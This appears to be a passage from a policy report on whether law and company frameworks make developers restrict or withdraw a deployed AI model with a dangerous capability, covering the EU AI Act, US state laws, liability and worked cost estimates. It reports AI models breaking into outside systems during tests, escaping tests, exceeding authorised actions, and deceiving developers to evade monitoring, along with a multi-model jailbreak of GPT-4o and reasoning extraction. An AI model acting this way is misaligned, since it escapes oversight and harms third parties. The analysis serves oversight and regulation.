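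A provider that intentionally or negligently refuses a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a breach of Article 55, to misleading answers and to refusing access for an evaluation. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million. The bans on particular outputs carry a higher limit of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

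Even so, a company could remain at risk of the fines for a long time. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes proposed rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on imposing a fine, up to ten years in total.

### What the Commission has done so far

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office first used its investigatory powers later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal questions. One covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) adds that providers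 of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

The Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to these questions, so a company that has found a dangerous capability would be taking a serious risk if it left that finding out when describing its safety testing.

The European Commission's public statements became sharper after OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

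The law allows providers to supply a model with dangerous abilities if they have reduced the risk enough, so her remark, though appealing, doesn't describe the law. It would also be a poor rule, because a company that honestly described a hazard would lose its product, while a rival with the same hazard could keep supplying its model by saying nothing.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The courts may have to settle this. The company with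 10 million requests a day couldn't rely on the lawyers' argument, because its model is already on sale.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Office asked how many incidents had happened, which of them took place in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had since changed. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

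Punto Informatico had already called the Commission's questions an investigation, but Virkkunen was more cautious in November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations are also possible. By early December, the Commission had apparently not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or used its strongest power, which had taken effect four months earlier, to ask anyone to restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93.

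### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident, such as a model helping to create a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

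The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of its risk assessments for internal model use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation.

A laboratory finding alone would probably not count as a critical safety incident, because most of the categories require actual harm. Perez points to an exception for a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out. The company in the running example could therefore know that its model can help with a nerve agent and have no incident to report.

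SB 53 would still forbid the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If its website claimed that the model could not give such help, the company should correct the claim as soon as its researchers proved otherwise.

SB 53 does not expressly require developers to withdraw a model, but a large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own published framework, which could include a commitment to withdraw one. This currently has little effect on deployed models. Perez found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contain promises to delay development, withhold a release or halt further development in some circumstances, but no commitment about a model already running. If a developer copied its EU commitment to withdraw a model into its Californian framework, California might be able to enforce it too.

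New York's RAISE Act came closer to a general duty. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That wording could have covered a developer that knew of a hazard and had no adequate way to control it. Perez records that New York repealed and replaced the text in March 2026, before it took effect. The replacement largely follows California's law and appears to have dropped the ban on deploying such models.

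Developers in New York must still publish a framework and report incidents, starting on 1 January 2027. They have 72 hours to report, much less than California's usual 15 days. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that relies on there being no bar on deployment should have a lawyer confirm this in the final text.

Illinois's SB 315 appears to go further than either law on outside scrutiny because it provides for independent audits, but it doesn't appear to go further on withdrawal. The same caution applies to its final wording and starting date. An audit could matter a great deal to a company with aggregate knowledge if the auditor tests the model or reads the test results, but an auditor who only checks that the company followed its own procedures might never find the problem.

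The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, could change all of these duties. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a summary published on 19 November describes a version that would instead keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one, but that no revised bill had followed.

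### The AI Kill Switch Act

No federal AI law in the US lets an official order a company to stop running a model. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was an export-control measure. A bill introduced in July would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

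The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. According to Perez, developers would have to remain able to stop the model from producing answers, end access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to preserve the weights and operating data when ordered to, and report covered incidents within 15 days. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

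Knowing that a model has a dangerous capability would probably not be enough to trigger an order. The Secretary could act only after a covered incident, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the incident must happen outside structured testing. That limit may exclude the attack on Hugging Face that prompted the bill, because it began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. It would also exclude our company's laboratory finding. If the sponsors want officials to prevent a catastrophe, the bill should let them act on strong evidence of a hazard before an incident occurs.

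Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, opposes the bill. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use it quickly against a cyberattack, and that companies might treat the legal minimum as proof of safety and do no more. The first objection is reasonable for an attack that lasts minutes, but weaker for a hazard that a company has known about for weeks, because officials would have time to decide. The second is a risk with any safety standard, but a company that cannot shut its model down is worse off than one that has only the legal minimum.

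As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

### Compensation under the EU's new liability rules

Besides facing fines from regulators, a company may have to compensate people its model harms. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The older directive still governs earlier products, so it probably covers the company's existing model. A major new version released in 2027 would probably fall under the new directive.

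The new directive expressly defines software as a product, including software people use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data they don't use professionally. They can't claim under the directive for purely financial loss or invasion of privacy.

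Suppose a criminal uses the company's model to write ransomware that destroys a family's photographs. The family would have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the loss. The criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the company's liability to the family, although the company can try to recover any compensation it pays from him. The company could still argue that the model may not have caused the loss, because he would have found the same code elsewhere.

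The company's continuing control over its model weakens some of its legal defences. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a product was probably not defective when it entered the market. That defence fails if the defect arose because the manufacturer updated the software, or because it didn't supply an update needed for safety. A company that hosts a model can change the safeguards at any time, so a court may judge the model by how safe it was on the day of the harm.

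Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. The manufacturer's own ignorance of the defect is not enough. If the company's researchers have demonstrated the capability, the company can hardly claim that it was undiscoverable. The defence would be stronger for harm that happened before anyone had a test that could reveal the capability. Member states may restrict the defence further.

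The rules on evidence help claimants who could never afford to test a large model. Once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. A claimant may be able to succeed without fully explaining the fault, as in the Boston Scientific ruling on pacemakers.

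The directive doesn't require anyone to withdraw a product, and its only penalty is compensation, which has no upper limit. This can still affect the decision to withdraw one, because a company that leaves a known hazard in place will have to pay for the harm that a court attributes to it.

### Warnings and recalls in US law

In the US, the Restatement (Third) of Torts has a volume on product liability that deals with dangers discovered after a sale. Section 10 makes a seller liable if it fails to give a warning that a reasonable seller would have given. It sets four conditions:

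- the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- the seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they don't know of the risk;
- the warning can reach them, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Constructive knowledge is therefore enough, and many state courts recognise a duty of this kind.

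Warning every user is a poor remedy for a capability that criminals want, because it would alert the people who might misuse it. It may also fail to reach the people in danger, who may never have used the model and whom the developer cannot identify. But the developer can identify its business customers, and some of them could act on a warning. For example, a school that offers the model to its pupils could switch off image uploads, and a software firm could review the code that the model had written.

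Recall is a much rarer duty. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if it acts unreasonably after a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires a recall, or after it voluntarily begins one. Knowing about the danger does not create a duty to recall, partly because of the cost of finding and replacing thousands of machines sold years ago.

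That reason hardly applies to a hosted model, which the company can change or switch off itself. Each day of service is also arguably a new act, for which the company would owe ordinary care. An injured person could argue that continuing to supply a model known to be dangerous is negligent, without claiming that the company had a duty to recall it. Section 11 fits an open-weight model better, because the developer no longer controls the copies it has released.

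All of this assumes that a court will treat a model as a product, which is not yet settled in the US. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a mother sued the company behind a chatbot after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to go ahead where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas the chatbot expressed. A claim that a model gave somebody instructions for a weapon could be hard to place in either category.

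### Seven binding stops in forty instruments

Perez searched forty instruments, including laws, treaties, technical standards and companies' own policies, for any binding requirement to stop an AI system. He counted powers for officials to order a halt, duties on companies to carry one out, and requirements to build the ability to halt into a system. He also counted orders to end a legal violation if obeying them might require the company to stop offering the system. Seven instruments qualified: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law.

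These duties differ greatly in strength. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a company that licenses out its system must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if it knows that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but everyone else can go on using the system. Vietnam's law is much broader. After a serious incident, the developer must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also demand a suspension. One of the Chinese measures requires a provider of humanlike chatbots to limit or stop its service if it discovers a major security threat. The discovery itself seems to trigger this duty, so it is unusually well suited to cases where a developer knows that its model has a prohibited capability but can't locate it.

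Article 93 is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to the general-purpose model other companies build into their products. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to have a stop button or similar procedure, but Perez notes that no public authority has the power to use it. If a business customer puts its own name on such a system or substantially modifies it, the provider's duties can pass to the customer. The original developer may then be the only company able to switch off the model, but no longer be responsible for the system.

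Most of the instruments also assume that a system can be stopped at a single point. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, may run on one company's servers while the model runs on another's. If the developer switches off the model, instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect. Perez found no instrument that provides for stopping several parts at once or sets out the order in which to stop them. None covers the servers, chips or power supply.

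The figure of seven in forty understates how common binding stops are in the law. Thirteen of the forty are state laws about companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem, and another 14 are standards, voluntary commitments and other documents that are not ordinary laws or regulations. Leaving out those 14 and counting the chatbot laws once, seven of the remaining 14 contain a binding stop. The survey also excludes laws that forbid a particular output, laws about existing activities such as driving, and general enforcement powers. These exclusions make sense for a study of AI law, but a developer can still receive a court injunction or an export-control order. Perez says his list is probably incomplete.

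His conclusion is still persuasive for a company with aggregate knowledge. Apart from the EU's rules, the American and European measures he surveyed rarely tell a developer what to do about a dangerous general-purpose model before it causes harm. The table compares the main EU and US rules.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the company must know | What it must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
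| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Supplying a model with systemic risk | Nothing, because it has to find out | Test, reduce risks, report serious incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A request from the Commission | Nothing beyond the request | Comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The same |
| California SB 53 | Developing a frontier model, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | For incident reports, that an incident has happened | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation |
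| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill only) | A covered incident | That an incident has happened | Keep the ability to shut down, report, obey orders | $20 million a day |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm from a defective product | Nothing | Pay compensation | No upper limit |
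| US Restatement, section 10 | A substantial risk discovered after sale | What a reasonable seller would know | Warn people, if a warning would help | Damages |
| US Restatement, section 11 | A government recall order or a voluntary recall | Knowledge alone creates no duty | Carry out the recall with reasonable care | Damages |

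## Choosing between safeguards, limited access and withdrawal

The company with 10 million requests a day knows that its model has a prohibited capability and has failed to remove it. It could add a classifier, turn some users away, switch off a feature or shut the model down, and the law mostly leaves that choice to the company.

### From limits on users to shutdown

The list of responses that O'Brien and colleagues drew up in 2023 starts with limits on who may use the model. A developer can block particular people, which leaves other users unaffected but fails as soon as a blocked user opens another account. Admitting only approved users is much stronger, but the developer must then have their identities checked, and a student or tiny company may have no credentials to show. Approval also fails if a criminal takes over an approved account. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional scenarios,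 a company under attack decides for this reason not to keep its model available to approved customers.

A developer can also limit use of the model, for example by capping prompts per hour or the number of applications that other companies build on it. A cap hampers a propaganda campaign that needs 50,000 different messages, and it slows a user who repeats a refused request until it works. It does very little to stop someone who needs a single good answer on nerve agents. The cap will also affect a law firm that feeds the model thousands of contracts, though people who ask a few questions a day won't notice it.

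Limits on features include shortening the text the model can take in, resetting long conversations and no longer letting customers retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues also include output filters, although a filter constrains a model rather than restricting it. Limits on features work best when misuse depends on a feature that few honest users need. If the capability appeared only after 40 turns, resetting the conversation after 20 might be enough. But a developer with aggregate knowledge often doesn't know which requests trigger the capability, so it may switch off a popular feature and find that the capability still works.

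A developer can limit how the model is used through rules or technical barriers. A rule against using the model to run safety-critical equipment affects only customers who obey it, unless the developer knows its customers well enough to catch violations. Cutting the model off from the web and other software is harder to evade, but it severely impairs any product that relies on those connections. The developer could also replace the general model with narrower versions trained for particular jobs, though these may still have the capability.

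Shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, cutting the power to its servers or destroying the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may also have to withdraw earlier versions if they might have the same fault. Shutdown stops all use of the developer's own copies, but it also breaks the applications that customers have built, which could lead to deaths in some industries. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay down after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Hardly anyone depended on either by then, so these cases are weak evidence of how hard it would be to shut down a model that hospitals have used for a year.

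Unless the developer shuts the model down, the capability can still spread through distillation, in which somebody with legitimate access collects the model's answers and trains a second model on them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the second model can learn dangerous cybersecurity skills without inheriting the safeguards. Many harmless answers about programming might be enough to pass on skills that are useful for attacks, so the developer cannot rely on blocking forbidden questions alone.

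Developers can combine these measures and adjust them over time. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company learns that people are using its model to run automated agents against a small country's government. The company brings back a limit on hourly prompts for everyone except customers such as emergency services and energy companies. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits.

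### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

Developers usually apply several safeguards in sequence, hoping that one will catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, calls this defence in depth. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of it, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that isolating a powerful model is not enough on its own.

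Suppose that a classifier checks each request and another checks each answer, and let $A$ and $B$ be the events that the first and the second miss a harmful attempt. The chance that both miss it is

$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A),$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the chance that the second classifier misses an attempt that the first has already missed. Multiplying the two separate failure rates is correct only if this equals $P(B)$, the second classifier's failure rate on all attempts. That is rarely a safe assumption, since attempts that fool one classifier tend to be the difficult ones.

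Multiplying classifiers' miss rates can greatly underestimate how many harmful attempts will succeed. Of 1,000 such attempts, 980 might be crude and 20 cleverly disguised. If each of two classifiers catches every crude attempt but misses half of the disguised ones, each misses 10 attempts, or 1%. Multiplying 1% by 1% gives a predicted success rate of one in 10,000. But each disguised attempt has a one-in-four chance of getting past both classifiers, so about five of the 1,000 will succeed, 50 times the predicted rate. With four such classifiers and 1,000 attempts a day, multiplication would predict one success in about 270 years, but the real rate would be more than one a day.

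Safeguards can share weaknesses when, say, a developer trains two classifiers on the same examples or uses one model to write the test prompts for both. Hostile users also look for a way of disguising requests that gets past all the safeguards, and they reuse it once they find it, so the disguised share of attempts will probably grow. Choosing safeguards that depend on different evidence helps. For instance, an identity check doesn't depend on the wording of the request, and monitoring the model's internal activity may reveal something that isn't apparent from the wording.

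A developer should measure how often attempts to use the prohibited capability get through the complete system, using testers who know how the system works. To learn what a second classifier adds, the developer should test it on attempts that have already got past the first.

The second classifier in the example was still useful, because it halved the number of successes from ten to five, but it also wrongly blocks some harmless requests. If each classifier wrongly blocks 1% of them, and the two rarely make the same mistake, together they will block nearly 2%. Extra safeguards also use computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its most capable models adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

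### What each option costs

Suppose the company in the running example receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful attempts that would each succeed if nothing stopped them. A classifier that catches 99% of these attempts lets 10 through. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, it blocks about 100,000 of them a day. Fewer than one in 100 blocked requests is then a real attempt, so closing an account after a single alarm would mostly punish innocent people.

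If verifying every user's identity cut harmful attempts to 50 a day, the same classifier would let through one every two days. That estimate may be optimistic, because people who still try after an identity check are likely to be more determined than those who gave up. Verification also keeps out honest users who can't or won't prove who they are, and the table uses an assumed total loss of 2 million harmless requests a day. Each harmless request is worth 10 cents to the person who makes it.

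| Option | Harmful answers a day | Harmless requests lost a day | Value lost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 1,000 | None | None |
| Classifier | 10 | 100,000 | $10,000 |
| Classifier and verified access | 0.5 | 2 million | $200,000 |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 10 million | $1 million |

Moving from the classifier alone to verified access costs another $190,000 a day and prevents 9.5 harmful answers a day, or $20,000 for each one prevented. Moving from verified access to withdrawal costs a further $800,000 a day and prevents one more harmful answer every two days, or $1.6 million for each one prevented. On these figures, the company should rely on the classifier alone if a harmful answer does less than $20,000 of damage on average, verify its users if the damage is between $20,000 and $1.6 million, and withdraw the model if the damage is greater.

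The boundaries would be different with real figures, and a company must obey a legal ban whatever the calculation shows. But the calculation does show why a single rule for all prohibited capabilities would work badly: writing a fraudulent email and giving a recipe for nerve gas may both be prohibited, yet they fall on different sides of these boundaries.

### When one success could be catastrophic

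Average damage is hard to estimate when most harmful answers lead to nothing but one might lead to a disaster. Suppose that one harmful answer in 100,000 results in an attack that kills 10,000 people, and that the company values preventing a death at $10 million, roughly the value US government agencies use. The average damage per answer is then $1 million, and the company should verify its users but keep the model running. If the true rate is one in 50,000, the average is $2 million and the company should withdraw the model. No company could tell which rate is right, because it cannot wait for several attacks and count them.

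The performance of the safeguards is uncertain too. Say the company is 95% confident that verified access lets through one harmful answer every two days, but sees a 5% chance that attackers have found a way to get 50 a day. The expected number is

$$0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 50 \approx 3,$$

or six times the company's estimate. Most of the danger comes from the possibility that the company is wrong about its safeguards. More tests with ordinary requests would hardly reduce it, but a determined attack by outside experts might.

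For the worst hazards, setting a limit on the chance of disaster makes more sense than balancing average losses. With the classifier alone, about 3,650 harmful answers would get through in a year, and the chance of an attack would be about 3.6%. Verified access would reduce that chance to about 0.2%. Many people would still find a 0.2% chance of 10,000 deaths far too high.

Some people would go further and ban the deployment of any model with a prohibited capability that nobody can remove. Their best argument is that the convenience in the table goes to the company's users, while the harm falls on people who may never have heard of the company and never agreed to the risk. A ban would also give developers a strong reason to filter their training data.

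But the rule would probably take nearly every capable general-purpose model off the market, because so many prohibited capabilities are combinations of lawful ones. Even the EU's ban on certain image generators lets a provider keep the capability if its safeguards are good enough. The rule would also give developers more reason not to test. A narrower version is much easier to defend. Developers should not offer a model to the public if a single successful misuse could kill thousands of people and they can't show that their safeguards hold against skilled attackers.

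### When other models offer the same ability

Withdrawing the model stops its harmful answers, but some of its users will go elsewhere. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 daily attempts move to a rival whose classifier catches only 90% of them. The rival's model would then give 30 harmful answers a day, three times as many as the company's model gave with its classifier running, so the withdrawal would leave the public worse off.

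The best argument for counting only marginal risk and residual risk (the risk that remains once safeguards are in place) is that restrictions are meant to prevent harm. Restricting a model doesn't prevent any if criminals simply use another website instead.

However, lawful users can also change supplier. In the earlier comparison, withdrawal cost $800,000 a day more than verified access and prevented one harmful answer every two days. If 80% of the people seeking those answers would get them from a rival, withdrawal prevents only one every ten days, and the cost of preventing each rises from $1.6 million to $8 million. But if rivals can also replace 80% of what lawful users lose, the extra cost of withdrawal falls to $160,000 a day and the cost per harmful answer returns to $1.6 million. Substitutes therefore favour keeping the model only if criminals can replace it more easily than lawful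 users can. When the prohibited capability is a rare ability in chemistry, lawful users seem likely to replace the model more easily, because a dozen other models can do ordinary tasks such as drafting a letter equally well.

Risk can also build up when developers compare each new model only with those already available. If five developers in turn each release a model that is 10% more dangerous than the last, each can say that its own model adds little, yet the fifth is about 61% more dangerous than the models available before the first. A fixed baseline, like the tools of 2021 that OpenAI uses for one of its thresholds, avoids this problem but may count risks that the public already faces. A developer could reasonably use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards, and today's alternatives to decide whether withdrawing it would achieve anything.

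### Models, systems and uses

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a premise of this whole discussion, that safety is a property of the model. They argue that whether an output is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. The same persuasive email asking staff to click on a link could be a fraud or an announcement from their own IT department. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email.

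Riegler and colleagues support a similar view with their experiments on harnesses. They had five copies of a very small model, which runs on consumer hardware, attack GPT-4o together and learn from one another's successes. The success rate, as scored by an automated judge, rose from about 33% in the first two rounds to about 66% in the later ones. Withdrawing a leading model would not have stopped the attack, since anyone could run the small model. Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting models is necessary but not sufficient, and that whoever controls a system and can foresee its behaviour should have to assess it. They point out that the roles defined in EU law, such as provider and importer, don't clearly cover a person who only builds a harness.

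This argument is persuasive for email fraud and for ransomware, which is made of lawful parts. It is much weaker for a capability that needs no surrounding system. A correct recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous as soon as somebody reads it, and an email scanner won't catch it. Also, only the developer of a hosted model sees the requests from every application built on it. If a thousand companies build harnesses around the same model, asking each of them to build a chemical weapons filter would be strange when the developer could build one for all of them.

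The company in the example runs a system as well as a model. Because of the argument, it may decide to spend less effort on changing the model's weights and more on the rest of the system, but it is still responsible.

### The rules developers set for themselves

Several large developers have written plans for what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI first published its plan, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI promises to delay deployment or add safeguards until the risk is lower if it judges a model's risk unacceptable. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal group of safety staff recommends what to do,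 and the company's leaders decide.

That version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The rule bases the decision on marginal risk, and its conditions offer some protection against a race to the bottom.

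Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause, and it relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. But a promise to pause is most valuable when competition is close, because a company is most tempted to carry on then, and the new policy no longer makes that promise in those conditions.

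Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended commitments that companies revise as they go. He compared them to the early version of a product, which a company releases, watches for problems and improves. He thought critics should pay less attention to the commitments' lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise them and whether companies settle the questions they leave open. This is sensible advice for a young field, but it makes it hard to tell whether a company changed a commitment because it learned something or because it found the commitment too burdensome. A partial test is whether the company explains what evidence changed its mind.

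Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53. He takes this as a sign that a company may submit one document for the law and follow another in practice. If he is right, California may be unable to enforce a promise made in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

None of this gives the company in the running example much guidance because, as Perez found, the largest developers' frameworks don't commit them to withdrawing a deployed model.

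### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had to apply its framework under pressure in August 2026. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, and OpenAI was preparing to release a new model, Astra, which it said had played no part in the attack.

On 7 August OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security describes that level as the ability to find unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or to plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI stressed that its assessment was preliminary, but it paused all work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted before confirming that the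 model had the suspected capability.

On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, announcing that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI had also begun to monitor all of Astra's use of software tools. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For likely breaches of the most important security limits, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

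OpenAI said at the same time that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It explained that much of the document dated from 2023 and that its models were now approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Rewriting a rule just as it begins to apply looks bad, but the fairest test in this case is what OpenAI did in the meantime. It made its controls stricter and accepted delays, which counts in its favour.

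On 1 September, after 25 days of further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first from OpenAI to meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to selected organisations and then more widely. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI gives only a small group of chosen testers full access to the prohibited capability.

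OpenAI handled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, differently. It halted the rollout on 28 September because of safety concerns among its researchers, according to a list of that year's incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

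Limiting access was a reasonable response to GPT-6 Astra, which was dangerous mainly because hostile people might use it. Keeping them away from its most dangerous abilities reduced the risk. Limiting access would have been a poor response to a model that exceeds its instructions, because such a model can cause damage while working for an honest customer. In the running example, any of the 10 million daily requests might go wrong, not just the 1,000 hostile ones. Verifying users would hardly help, and a classifier that reads their requests would find nothing suspicious.

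By November OpenAI had described a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with stronger safeguards. OpenAI reports that in one internal test, attackers recovered the model's hidden reasoning in 0.2% of attempts, compared with 54% for GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards. That is a large improvement in protection against distillation, but it doesn't show that the newer model stays within its instructions.

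OpenAI made all these decisions before release, when it could wait without disappointing customers. A company that finds the same hazard in a model already on sale has to decide while people are using it. If the decision took 25 days, the public would be exposed throughout unless the company restricted the model immediately.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed two separate delays. Some news reports treated them as one, but Scripps News reported them separately.

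Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's reason, that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Separately, it postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that no incident had caused this postponement.

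Outsiders can't easily judge how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors about the training delay in a filing of 26 October, and it released new versions of two products, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. The filing is some evidence that the delay was real, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but it doesn't show that the delay was long enough.

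The release pause is the more useful precedent for a developer with aggregate knowledge. Anthropic treated an inadequate classifier as reason enough to hold a model back, without waiting for anyone to misuse it. The same reasoning could apply to a deployed model if new tests showed that its classifier fell below the standard its abilities require, though Anthropic didn't commit to that.

### Whether a public authority should decide

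In the last two cases, companies that earn money from the models made all the decisions. This is the main reason to give the final decision to a public authority. A developer receives most of the revenue from keeping a model available but bears only part of the harm, and if it alone withdraws the model, its competitors may take its customers. Amodei himself, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, says nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution".

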